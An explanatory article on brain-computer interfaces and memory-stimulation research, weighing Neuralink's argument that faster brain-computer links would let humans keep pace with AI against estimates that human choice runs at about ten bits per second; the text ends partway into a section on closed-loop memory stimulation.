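# Neural interfaces, cognitive augmentation and whether enhanced humans would remain the agents who matter in a future with advanced AI

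## What neural interfaces do and the three questions they raise

A neural interface is a device that records from the nervous system, stimulates it, or both, and exchanges signals with a computer. It is also called a brain-computer interface (BCI), a term the computer scientist Jacques Vidal introduced in 1973. Researchers develop implanted interfaces mainly for people who cannot move or speak because of a spinal injury, a stroke or a disease such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). According to Swetlitz, Rai and Tong in *What makes brain implants more than just a sci-fi fantasy*, only hundreds of people had received an implanted interface as of May 2026, and few companies had permission to sell one outside clinical trials.

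Some technologists hope for more from neural interfaces. Elon Musk, founder of the implant company Neuralink, argues that progress in AI will make humans obsolete unless they augment themselves by merging with it. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025), a philosophical study of AI as a means of human enhancement, notes that the details of this radical augmentation are much less clear than the reasoning behind it.

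### From neuron to cursor

Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses called spikes. In the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, the pattern of spikes changes with the movement a person attempts, even when the muscles no longer respond. Singer-Clark, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click*, used these patterns in a 45-year-old man with ALS, trial participant T15. Surgeons had placed four small silicon arrays in his motor cortex, each with 64 electrodes.

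The system sampled the voltage at all 256 electrodes 30,000 times a second and filtered out everything except the frequencies in which spikes show up. For each electrode it then computed two quantities: the number of times the voltage dipped past a set threshold, which is a rough count of nearby spikes, and the power of the filtered signal. Every 10 milliseconds this gave a list of 512 numbers. The decoder, the software that turns neural signals into a command, converted the list into a cursor velocity:

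vₜ = α vₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) β D fₜ

Here fₜ is the list of 512 numbers at time t, and D is a table of weights that maps it to a horizontal and a vertical speed. The constant β sets how fast the cursor moves. The constant α, usually about 0.9, mixes in the previous velocity so that the cursor does not jitter. This smoothing also delays changes of direction. When α is 0.9, half of a change takes effect after about 70 milliseconds. A separate classifier detected attempted clicks.

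The weights in D came from a calibration game in which T15 tried to move the cursor to a series of targets. The researchers couldn't observe his intentions directly, so they fitted the weights by assuming that he always wanted to go straight to the target. For the first 25 seconds the computer alone moved the cursor while the decoder trained. Once the decoder's average error fell below 80 degrees (guessing would give 90), the cursor followed a weighted sum of his decoded signal and a push from the computer towards the target. By 34 seconds the error had reached 60 degrees and the computer's share had dropped to zero. He hit his first target unaided at 40 seconds. In later sessions he selected the right square in 93% of 1,263 trials.

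### Stimulation and closed loops

Neural interfaces can also send signals into the brain. A small current through an electrode makes nearby neurons fire, and the effect depends on where those neurons are. Stimulating the area of cortex that handles touch produces a sensation. *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation* comes from a trial in which people with tetraplegia use implanted arrays both to control devices and to feel touch in their paralysed limbs.

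*Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) reviews the longest record of such stimulation, which covers five people who were followed for between two and ten years and received more than 170 million pulses. On 53 occasions a sensation outlasted the stimulation, usually by less than ten seconds and never painfully. The current participants needed to feel anything rose slowly over the years. Because the sessions were short and closely monitored, the record does not establish a safe dose for all-day stimulation. Producing a feeling of touch is also still far from conveying a fact or a sentence.

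In a closed loop, recorded brain activity controls stimulation. The established example is adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. *Advanced Therapeutics in Parkinson's Disease* explains that conventional deep brain stimulation delivers pulses at settings a clinician fixed in advance, whatever the brain is doing. The adaptive version measures beta activity, a rhythm of 13 to 35 hertz that accompanies slowness and rigidity, and adjusts stimulation strength as that activity rises and falls. In ADAPT-PD, the main trial of the method in patients' homes, participants spent longer in good motor states without troublesome involuntary movements, according to *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation*. The trial was small. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* reports 68 participants at the start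 and 30 in the randomised comparison of two adaptive modes, and it cites other studies that found no advantage over fixed settings.

The patient takes no part in these adjustments. A cursor implant waits for the user to attempt something, whereas the adaptive stimulator acts on a rhythm of which the patient may be quite unaware. (Cursor researchers also write of "closed-loop control", by which they mean that the user sees the cursor move and corrects it. No stimulation is involved.)

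### Types of electrode and what they cost the patient

Electrodes closer to neurons pick up more detail, but implanting them is harder on the patient. Arrays that penetrate the cortex, like T15's, can detect the spikes of individual neurons, but surgeons must open the skull and the membrane under it to insert them (Chetty, Kacker and colleagues, *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface*, 2025). The best safety data come from BrainGate, the research programme that T15 joined. It followed 14 people for a total of 12,203 days between 2004 and 2021, and Xing and colleagues report 68 adverse events related to the device, six of them serious. About half of the 68 were skin problems around the incision or the connector that passes through the scalp. A study of 20 arrays by the BrainGate team, described in Infobae's *Implantes cerebrales en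 personas con parálisis siguieron captando señales* (2026), found that they recorded for up to 7.3 years with only a modest average decline, although three lost much of their signal within the first year.

Electrodes on the surface of the brain record the summed activity of many neurons and leave the tissue intact, though implanting them still requires surgery through the skull. The signal is detailed enough to decode speech. *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis* describes work with three participants with such electrodes.

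The company Synchron avoids opening the skull. Its Stentrode is a mesh tube with 16 electrodes, which doctors thread up through the jugular vein into a large vein beside the motor cortex. In recordings from five participants over up to a year, Chetty and colleagues could reliably tell attempted movement from rest, which is enough to control a click. A six-person trial produced no serious events in the brain or blood vessels that investigators linked to the device, according to Fierce Biotech's *Synchron's brain-computer interface clears year-long safety study*. Patients in an earlier trial had to take anti-clotting drugs for a year. Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026) reports that the company paused trials of its second version in November 2026 because of a faulty cable, which the company said posed no safety problem.

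Scalp sensors carry virtually no risk of injury, according to *Motor activity in gamma and high gamma bands recorded with a Stentrode*, but someone has to fit them every day. They sit 14 to 20 millimetres from the cortex, and the skull weakens and blurs the signal. In *Measuring motor intent for BCI control*, Chetty, Bennett and colleagues (2026) recorded from a scalp cap and a Stentrode at the same time in a single patient, a man with ALS. They discarded 5% of the trials because of interference, nearly always in the scalp recording. The Stentrode generally showed the stronger response to attempted movement, though only in some frequency bands and conditions. Synchron's chief executive is a co-author of the study.

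### Restoration, augmentation and the screen

Restoration returns an ability lost to illness or injury, while augmentation gives an ability beyond what the person, or people generally, would normally have. T15's cursor is a borderline case. It is meant to restore ordinary use of a computer, but he moves the pointer with his thoughts, which healthy people cannot do. Erler and Müller call such cases therapeutic enhancements and put COVID-19 vaccines in the same class, because these protect health by adding an immunity that people do not normally have. For keeping up with AI, what a device lets someone do matters more than how it does it, and so far devices have restored abilities. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that T15 communicates through a speech decoder at 56 words a minute, which has let him keep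 a full-time job but would give no advantage to someone who can talk.

AI can augment people without an implant, since anyone with a phone can put questions to a powerful model. Erler and Müller distinguish enhancements, which alter a person's own functioning, from tools such as a calculator, which does multiplication for its users without making them any better at it. By that standard, an implant that only passed questions to a chatbot would still be a tool, even though it was inside the body. The case for surgery therefore depends on what an implant adds over using the same AI on a phone.

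For T15 it adds a great deal. Before the implant he managed 6.3 words a minute with a head-operated mouse and 6.8 through an expert interpreter. Against an eye tracker, which needs no surgery, the advantage is less uniform. Card and colleagues measured his task-level information rate, the number of bits per second by which his choices settled the outcome, on grids of squares:

| Grid | Implant | Eye tracker |
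|---|---|---|
| 36 large squares | 1.67 bits per second | 2.59 bits per second |
| 196 small squares | 2.90 bits per second | 0.80 bits per second |

The eye tracker's lead on the large squares may be exaggerated, because the implant's score there comes from early sessions, before the researchers had tuned the cursor settings. T15 uses both, usually gaze for the interface's buttons and the neural cursor for his own computer. The implant requires wires through his skin, a rack of computers in the house and about 20 minutes of setup by a carer each day. The same implant would add little or nothing for a healthy person, who can already speak and use both hands. Neuralink argues that a much faster connection would change this.

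### Who acts

We can call someone a relevant agent with respect to an outcome if the outcome would have been different had they chosen otherwise. For the first 25 seconds that T15 used the cursor, it would have gone to the target whatever he attempted, so he was not a relevant agent with respect to its path. His influence grew gradually between 25 and 34 seconds, and after that he was a relevant agent. But even at the start he was relevant to what the decoder learned, because it would have learned the wrong weights if he had imagined the wrong movements.

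Tests of this form have a well-known problem with backups. Suppose a user steers a cursor to a target, but the computer would have moved it there if he had not. His signal moved the cursor, yet he does not count as relevant under the test because the outcome would have been the same without it. That result looks wrong as an account of what caused the movement, but it is reasonable if the concern is whether humans still steer events, because a person is not steering if a machine would correct his every departure from the plan.

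The test also concerns choices, and a signal can come from a user's brain without the user having decided anything. Erler and Müller ask whether a user would be fully responsible for a harmful command that an implant decoded from an "automatic" thought, over which the user had little or no control.

T15's speech decoder uses one network to convert his neural activity into probabilities for the sounds of English, and language models then select the most likely words. This is a form of shared control, in which the user's decoded signal and an AI system's estimate jointly determine the action. T15 keeps some control over the wording because he can see the sentence and change it, as he did with 12.9% of the 183,060 sentences that Card and colleagues analysed.

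Being relevant is different from being conscious. Erler and Müller quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. The definition deliberately leaves open whether such a system would have any experience. It could determine many outcomes whether or not it felt anything.

Relevance also doesn't confer moral status, which means that a being's interests or rights count for their own sake. Xing and colleagues describe a woman in Utrecht whose only way to start a conversation, for more than three years, was a surface implant. She stopped using it seven and a half years after the operation, when her control became unreliable. Her interests counted as much after that as before, even if she could bring about less.

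Users' feeling of control, or sense of agency, can also differ from their actual control. *Research participants as 'pioneers'* quotes Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, as saying that the cursor was sometimes "moving before I think it to move". The decoder may have detected a movement his brain was preparing before he was aware of it, or it may just have been very fast. Either way, his brain was controlling a cursor that seemed to him to move first. Users can also make the opposite error and believe they aimed the cursor entirely by themselves when the computer subtly helped.

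### Who gets the capability

The person who wears a device need not be the one who gains from it. Erler and Müller describe a BrainCo headband, tried in some Chinese schools, that measures pupils' brain activity and gives teachers data on how attentive the pupils are. If the readings are accurate, which critics doubt, the new ability belongs primarily to the teacher.

Implants are different because the ability depends on the maker as well as the patient. When several threads of Arbaugh's implant slipped out of his brain in 2024, he lost control of the cursor until Neuralink rewrote the software, which he could not have done himself. Price and access matter too, because an ability that only a few people can get may leave everyone else worse off than before.

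### What persists

Personal persistence is the survival of the same individual through change, though philosophers disagree about what that requires. Human persistence is the survival of humanity. Either can occur without the other. Barring great advances in medicine, everyone now alive will be dead within 150 years, but humanity will survive if they have children and their children do too. If instead no one had any more children and everyone died except one woman, whom implants kept alive for centuries, she would persist but humanity would have no future beyond her.

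Human persistence can mean the survival of the species *Homo sapiens*, of its descendants, or of a way of life. If our descendants became posthumans, beings whose capacities far exceed any human's, and no ordinary humans remained, the species would be extinct but its descendants would survive. Whether the way of life survived would depend on what the posthumans still cared about and did.

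## Neuralink's argument that a faster connection keeps humans in step with AI

Musk has made the case for merging with AI since at least February 2017, when he told the World Government Summit in Dubai that the problem was mostly the speed of the connection between people's brains and their digital selves. In April of that year the blogger Tim Urban spelled out the reasoning in *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a very long essay that drew on conversations with Musk. The argument has four premises:

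1. AI systems will become far more capable than people, and people who stay as they are will lose their influence over events.
2. The slow link between brain and computer is what holds people back.
3. An implant can make that link much faster.
4. Once the link is fast enough, the AI becomes a further layer of the person's self, and the person's will directs it.

If all four are true, people with implants will go on steering events however capable AI becomes.

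Musk complains mainly that people's output to computers is slow. A person can take in a great deal from a screen at a glance but has to answer with two thumbs. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes him as saying in 2018: "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow." In an August 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*), he forecast that implant users would reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit (a million bits) per second within five years. He also said people on the receiving end would need an implant to absorb signals that fast, so his plan requires faster input as well.

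Urban's essay describes the brain as two layers: the limbic system, which produces emotions and drives, and the cortex, which thinks and plans. (Neuroscientists regard such a clean division as a simplification.) On Musk's view, phones and computers already form a third, digital layer, which stores memories and answers questions but has a very slow connection to the other two. He argues that with a fast enough link, consulting an AI would feel like thinking, because people would no more experience it as an outside adviser than they do their own cortex. The essay also expresses the political hope that if billions of people each had their own AI layer, no company or government could keep the power of AI to itself.

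Musk argues in interviews that the person would direct the AI, because a more capable layer can serve a less capable one. He says the cortex is far more intelligent than the limbic system, yet spends most of its effort getting the limbic system what it wants. But the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one organism, so what harms one usually harms the other. A company trains an AI model separately and can change it at any time. One Neuralink user already drafts replies with Grok, a chatbot from another of Musk's companies. Even if the person and the AI felt like one mind, that would not show that the person was in charge, since a sense of agency does not prove control.

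### Where the trials stand

Neuralink's implant sits in the skull, and a surgical robot inserts its flexible threads into the cortex. Fortune (2024) puts the number of electrodes at over 1,000, about four times as many as T15 has. The company reported 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November. It also announced in November that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved its pivotal trial, the late-stage study that could support an application to sell the device. The approval covers the trial, not the implant, as Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* confirms part of the count from outside the company, reporting that surgeons at a London hospital operated on seven participants between October and December 2025.

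The performance figures all come from Neuralink. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which compiles the company's announcements, gives 8 to 10 bits per second as the average for an able-bodied person using a mouse. Several participants have reached that range, and one, Nick, passed 10 in his first week. Others have typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements that the software maps to letters. For speech, Neuralink is aiming for a conversational 140 words a minute in its VOICE trial, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). The company also says that it has seen no serious device-related adverse events, and that changes it made after the threads slipped in Arbaugh's brain improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants.

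In October 2026 Neuralink announced a new cursor record of 11.32 bits per second. This is one person's best result, so comparing it with the average for mouse users slightly favors the implant. The company credits the record to software. Its participants had by then produced more than 50,000 hours of recordings, over 9,000 of them from the first participant. Engineers used these recordings to train networks that turn noisy neural signals into a more stable form before a decoder interprets them. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* describes one test in which engineers moved a model from participant 9 to participant 2, leaving 99% of its weights unchanged, and it still did better than the decoder participant 2 had been using. The participants' recordings therefore improve Neuralink's product, and some of the added capability goes to the company.

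BrainGate published a peer-reviewed typing result in 2026. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group involved in the work, two participants, one with ALS and one with a spinal cord injury, looked at an ordinary keyboard layout on a screen. Each letter corresponded to moving a particular finger up, down or into a curl. The participants attempted the movements, the decoder turned their neural activity into letters, and a language model corrected the result. Calibration took as few as 30 sentences. The faster participant reached 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute, with 1.6% of words wrong. Neuralink's 40 words a minute is nearly twice as fast, but Tesla Mag gives no error rate for it, and people can type faster if they accept more mistakes.

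### Two ways to measure speed

A bit is the amount of information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Choosing one of eight equally likely options takes three bits, because three yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it. In general, choosing among N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits.

In a grid task the computer highlights one square after another and the user tries to click each. The usual formula for the rate is:

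B = log₂(N − 1) × (C − E) / t

N is the number of squares, C the number of correct selections, E the number of errors and t the time in seconds. Each error cancels a correct selection because the person would have to undo the error in real use. The formula has N − 1 because one option would have to serve as the undo key. If errors outnumber correct selections, the rate is zero.

Suppose a user faces a grid of 30 by 30 squares, and in one minute clicks 63 correctly and 3 wrongly. N is 900, so each selection counts as log₂ 899, or about 9.8 bits. Subtracting the wrong clicks from the correct ones leaves 60 in 60 seconds, or one a second. The rate is therefore about 9.8 bits per second, near the top of the range for a mouse.

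To reach 100 bits per second on the same grid, the user would have to make about ten correct selections every second. Reaching a megabit per second would take about 100,000. A larger grid would help little, because doubling the number of squares adds only one bit to each selection.

Figures from different tests need care. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* used a measure that depends on how hard each target is to hit and how long the movement takes. There the mouse came out between 4.8 and 6.4 bits per second, well below the 8 to 10 that Neuralink gives. (The Brainfingers device stayed under 0.5.)

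For text, the rate is the number of characters per second multiplied by the number of bits per character. One might expect a letter to be worth log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits, but English is so predictable that readers can usually guess what comes next. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that each character adds only about one bit. At 75 words a minute, with five characters to a word, a person produces 375 characters a minute, or 6.25 a second. This comes to 6.25 bits per second. The same conversion gives:

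| Text output | Words a minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGate finger typing | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink finger typing | up to 40 | 3.3 |
| T15's speech decoder | 56 | 4.7 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's goal for speech | 140 | 11.7 |

Even if Neuralink reaches its goal for speech, users will express themselves at about 12 bits per second, roughly as fast as most people already talk.

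### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, argue that the limit is in the mind and that no implant will remove it. They collected measurements of human performance from most of a century of laboratory studies and from more recent competitions. For each activity, they asked how many different actions the person could have taken in the time available, counting only differences that matter to the task. In typing, for example, which key a person presses counts but how hard they press it doesn't, because only the choice of key changes the text and so carries information.

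Several of their estimates take only a line of arithmetic:

| Activity | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing English at 120 words a minute | 10 bits | 1 second | 10 |
| Inspecting a scrambled Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Memorising a string of ones and zeros | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |

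The cube is the most telling case because competitors mostly just look during inspection. If slow fingers were the limit, inspection should be much quicker than the solving that follows, yet blindfolded solvers tend to spend about equal time on each. Solvers also have to memorise the cube, so memory could be the real limit. The card record partly answers this objection, because competitors there must remember the order for at least five minutes and still take it in at a similar rate.

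Some activities in the survey have rates well above 10 bits per second, including reading at 28 to 45 and object recognition at 30 to 50. The two estimates for speech, 13 and 39, differ largely because they rest on different assumptions about how predictable the next sound is. Xie and Alanwar (2026) use many of the same figures in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* and consider such estimates accurate to about an order of magnitude. The figure of 10 is therefore approximate. But even 50 is a twentieth of the 1,000 bits per second that Musk expects, so the case against his forecast would hold even if 10 were too low by a factor of five.

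Other parts of the nervous system handle far more than this. Zheng and Meister estimate that the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second, and that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about as much as the whole person expresses. They do not claim to know why so little gets through, but they mainly suggest that the senses process many things in parallel while thought proceeds one step at a time. At a party, people can follow only one conversation at a time. Chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, even though examining them all at once would give them a great advantage.

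Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for the impression that the mind holds far more than the mouth and fingers can express. They argue that because a person acting at 10 bits per second could do any one of about 1,000 things in the next second, the mind feels as though it contains all 1,000 at once. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead.

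### Standing, walking and catching one's balance

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei and his colleague Andrew Pruszynski object that the survey leaves out most of what the nervous system does. People stand, walk and recover from a stumble without thinking about it, and the signals that control these actions also carry information. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He nevertheless called Zheng and Meister's argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

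Zheng and Meister's discussion of unconscious processing is mainly about unconscious learning. They cite experiments in which kittens grew up seeing only vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The stripes covered about 40 of the 180 degrees of possible orientation, so the kittens' brains had learned log₂(180/40), or about two bits. This may well show that the senses leave less information in the brain than people assume, but it doesn't show how much information it takes to stay upright.

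Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential* estimates that bodily control involves about 465 bits per second. Paradromics has an interest in the answer because it makes a high-capacity implant that competes with Neuralink's. The estimate takes 14 groups of joints, gives each 10 possible positions and samples them 10 times a second (14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465). This is too high for the joints it includes, because it treats every position as independent of the others and of the position a tenth of a second before, while real limbs move smoothly and together. But the body has many more joints than 14, and they can take more than 10 positions, so the conclusion that movement involves more than 10 bits per second seems safe.

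Zheng and Meister recommend that a paralysed person tell a robot in a few words to fetch a drink, and leave the robot to work out the movement. Paradromics replies that patients want to make the movement themselves, and compares the alternative to having a robot play golf for you. That is a good reason to build implants with many electrodes for people who want to move again.

This does little for Musk's argument, because the additional bits only keep a person upright or guide an arm. Sending them to an AI would give it no decisions to carry out and no more information about what the user wanted. Paradromics itself sees the finding as a problem for the idea that implants will let people transcend their limits, since on Zheng and Meister's figures the mind limits the body.

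### What a device records and what a person says

The biomedical engineer Boxuan Jiang took the argument further in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (July 2026). Jiang points out that people use the word "bandwidth" for three different quantities. Device capacity is how much neural activity an implant can record or stimulate, which depends on the number of electrodes and their precision. Decodable states are the patterns in that activity that software can tell apart. Confirmed expression is what the user recognises and approves as their own message.

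T15's cursor shows how far apart these can be. His implant took 7.68 million voltage readings a second (256 electrodes, 30,000 times each). The software reduced them to 51,200 numbers a second, which the decoder used to move a cursor. With the cursor, he made choices at 2.9 bits per second. The millions of readings were still useful, because neurons are noisy and, as Jiang says, recovering even a slow message reliably may require a vast amount of raw data. But we shouldn't expect ten times as many readings to produce ten times as many choices.

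Companies' benchmarks can obscure the difference between how much information an implant can collect and how fast a person can choose things with it. Paradromics reports that its implant can transfer more than 200 bits per second, 10 to 20 times the rates in BrainGate's and Neuralink's clinical trials, but only the trial rates measure people's choices.

Jiang compares a powerful implant to a side-channel probe, a computer security term for a device that extracts a secret indirectly, for example from a chip's power consumption. Such an implant could detect a word the user considered and rejected, a movement he cancelled before making it, or an emotion he would prefer to keep private. None of these is communication until he selects and approves it. An implant that detects more therefore gives him more to approve, which takes attention, and people have little of it.

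Prediction can speed up communication for a while. Suppose an AI offers a user four replies of 20 words each and he picks one. The reply contains about 100 bits by the usual conversion, but his choice supplied only two of them and the AI supplied the rest. He produces many more words per minute, though his task-level information rate may not have changed. Jiang accepts that such methods bring real gains but expects those gains to shrink as the user's approval becomes the slowest step.

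Jiang's evolutionary argument for a limit is more speculative. Mammal brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand, yet their electrical rhythms have similar frequencies. One explanation is that muscles work at much the same speed in all mammals, and a brain has to match the speed of the muscles it controls. If so, human thought may have developed at the pace of the human body and may be unable to run hundreds of times faster. The similarity of the rhythms is well established, but we can't infer from it how fast a person can form a plan.

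### Why a skill is hard to upload

Musk's plan also needs a faster route into the brain. Jiang thinks enthusiasts who imagine downloading a skill like a file misunderstand what a skill is. A pattern of activity copied from a pianist's cortex would suit her hands, the strength of her muscles and the way her brain corrects a wrong note. In someone who has never played, with different hands and different habits of correction, the same commands would produce different movements. Likewise, a cyclist stays up by continually sensing and correcting small errors, and learns to do so by making those errors with their own body on a real bicycle.

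Jiang does not deny that stimulation might help people learn faster, for instance by giving them richer feedback while they practise, and researchers have also tried to use stimulation to improve memory. Jiang expressly leaves open whether one could write a fact or an abstract idea directly into the brain. This is a large exception, because someone trying to keep up with AI would presumably care more about knowledge than about playing the piano. But they would still have to think with the new knowledge at human speed.

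### The premise that fails

If Zheng, Meister and Jiang are right, healthy people form and approve choices about as slowly as they express them, so the slow link is not what holds them back and premise 2 is false for them. The premise is true of many paralysed people, who can make choices much faster than they can express them, and this is why implants help them so much. Neuralink's results fit this pattern. Its best users have slightly passed the average speed for a mouse, and nobody has yet come near 100 bits per second.

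Premise 3 could still be true in the sense that an implant can carry far more data, but its user would have few additional choices to send through it.

People could keep control of AI even over a slow connection, because a few bits can decide a great deal. Someone who picks one of 1,024 plans for an AI to carry out supplies only 10 bits. If the AI follows the plan faithfully, that person is a relevant agent with respect to the outcome, even if they made the choice by phone. In this case, their control depends on whether the AI offers worthwhile options and does as it is told. Premise 4 assumes that it does both, but a faster connection wouldn't ensure either.

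One person can still oversee only a limited number of decisions. At 10 bits per second for 16 waking hours, a person can supply 576,000 bits a day. If an AI system made a million decisions a day on their behalf, they could not give even a yes or no to each one, and would have to rely on general instructions and occasional checks.

Musk's best reply is that the survey measured the wrong thing. Nearly all its figures come from people who typed, spoke, moved or reported what they had memorised, and there might be a faster stream of thought that is never expressed in these ways. Jiang concedes that the size of this stream, if it exists, is an open empirical question. The cube and card records are evidence against it, since competitors had every reason to take in information faster if they could, but these contests test memory and perception rather than planning. Better evidence would come from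 an implant user who determined outcomes at, say, 100 bits per second and could afterwards recognise the choices as their own.

If researchers found such a stream, premise 2 would be true after all and a faster link would be worth having. Premise 4 would then depend on whether people could also approve their thoughts at the higher speed. If they could, Musk would be largely right about the connection, though a faster human might still have nothing to add to a capable AI. If they couldn't, the AI would either wait for approval, which would lose most of the gain, or act on thoughts the user had not yet endorsed. In the second case, the outcome would depend on activity in the user's brain, but the user would not have chosen much of it.

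## Memory prostheses and the evidence that stimulation can improve thinking

The implants described so far help people express choices they have already made. If healthy people think about as slowly as they talk, an implant that helped them keep up with AI would have to improve their thinking. Researchers have come closest to this with memory. Several groups have raised people's scores on memory tests by stimulating the brain, but nearly all their participants had epilepsy, and the gains were mostly in people whose memory was already poor.

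Epilepsy patients take part because many already have electrodes in their brains. When drugs fail to control someone's seizures, surgeons may implant electrodes temporarily to find out where the seizures start. Some patients volunteer for experiments while they wait in hospital.

### A prosthesis for the hippocampus

The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, is essential for forming new memories of events. Within it, signals pass from a region called CA3 to another called CA1. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018) tried to predict CA1's activity when a person memorises something successfully, and then to reproduce that activity by stimulation. They tested the method in eight patients, according to Beck (2018) in *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds*.

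Each patient first did a matching task while electrodes recorded spikes in both regions. A picture appeared on a screen, the screen went blank briefly, and the patient then had to pick the same picture out of four or five. The researchers fitted a separate model for each patient, using the recordings from correct answers. The model estimates how likely each CA1 neuron is to fire at a given moment from the recent spikes of all the recorded CA3 neurons. It is nonlinear, so two CA3 spikes close together can have a different effect from the sum of their individual effects.

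In a later session, the patient did the task again. When a picture appeared, the system fed CA3 activity into the model and sent small pulses to the CA1 electrodes in the pattern the model predicted. On other trials it sent random pulses or none.

Patients did 37% better on the matching task with the model's stimulation than without it. In a harder test, they looked at sets of three pictures and had to say which they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier. They did 35% better on pictures that had come with stimulation, although the system delivered none during the test. These are relative gains, so a rise from 60% correct to 81% would be a 35% gain. Random pulses left scores unchanged or lowered them, which suggests the pattern of stimulation mattered and not just the current.

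The patients saw every picture, and the stimulation only helped them retain it. So although Hampson described the method as a way to "write in" a patient's own code for memory, the experiment doesn't support the idea of downloading knowledge or skills.

### Who gained from it

The same group later analysed 25 patients. Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory*, used the original model in some of them and a second model in others. The second model looks for activity that goes with a category of picture, such as animals or tools, and produces one fixed pattern for each category. As a control, the researchers used random pulses or the pattern for the wrong category. With both models combined, the patients who received stimulation scored as follows on the delayed test:

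| Patients | No stimulation | Matching pattern | Random or wrong pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 with impaired memory | 61.9% | 75.5% | 56.4% |
| 12 with normal memory | 76.1% | 83.0% | 75.9% |

In relative terms, patients with impaired memory improved by 22% and those with normal memory by 9%. Even with stimulation, the impaired group scored slightly below the normal group without it, so the impaired group's improvement was restoration. The averages are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers left out pictures of buildings after finding that the second model's stimulation always lowered scores on them.

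The best evidence for augmentation comes from three patients who had normal memory and no history of head injury. With the original model, their scores rose from 68.6% to 91.8%, while random pulses made almost no difference. But three people are too few to rely on, and these three started below the average for patients with normal memory. Three other patients with normal memory, who had had serious head injuries, started at about 85% and gained nothing from the same model.

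Hampson hopes eventually to help people keep particular memories, such as where they live or what their grandchildren look like. As a step toward this, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tested the fixed patterns for five picture categories in 14 patients, in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic … of stimulus features and categories*. They had enough data to compare 67 combinations of patient and category. When the pattern matched the picture, memory improved significantly in nine combinations and worsened in five. When the pattern belonged to another category, memory improved in seven and worsened in nine.

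This is weak evidence that the patterns carry specific content. Each patient had only six or seven trials with the matching pattern in each category, which gave the experiment about a 10% chance of detecting a real effect in any one combination. The benefits again depended on whether the patient's memory was impaired. Among patients who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, five of the six with impaired memory improved in at least one category, compared with none of the four with intact memory. Roeder and colleagues also leave open whether the stimulation writes a memory code or only strengthens one already there.

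If researchers make the patterns more precise, someone will have to decide which memories to strengthen. In this experiment, a script assigned the pattern for each picture in advance, and the patients did not choose which pictures they got help with.

### When stimulation makes memory worse

Small studies have misled this field before. In 2012 researchers reported that stimulating the entorhinal region, the main gateway to the hippocampus, improved spatial memory by 64% in seven patients. In *Direct Electrical Stimulation of the Human Entorhinal Region and Hippocampus Impairs Memory* (2016), Jacobs, Miller and colleagues tried to replicate this result in 49 patients, who learned the positions of objects in a virtual space, or lists of words, while receiving 50 pulses a second.

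Neuroscience News' *Deep Brain Stimulation May Not Boost Memory* reports that no patient improved significantly, and that accuracy fell by an average of 9% with entorhinal stimulation and 8% with hippocampal stimulation. It also points to a possible flaw in the 2012 experiment. The objects stayed visible during the memory test, so patients may have spotted some of them rather than relying on memory.

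Jacobs's result does not directly contradict Hampson's, because Jacobs used a fixed frequency whatever the brain was doing, while Hampson's pulses followed each patient's own activity and never exceeded 20 a second on any channel. Small differences in method do seem to matter. In *Theta-burst microstimulation in the human entorhinal area improves memory specificity*, Titiz, Hill and colleagues (2017) sent very small currents through hair-thin electrodes in 13 patients and found that the patients recognised people more precisely. But the human evidence for Hampson's method still comes from the group that developed it. In *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, a review of memory prostheses, Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn that others have generalised too freely from the method's first eight patients.

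### Stimulating only when memory is about to fail

A second approach tries to catch lapses in memory rather than alter its content. In *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory* (Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues, 2018), 25 epilepsy patients studied lists of 12 nouns, did arithmetic as a distraction and then recalled as many of the nouns as they could.

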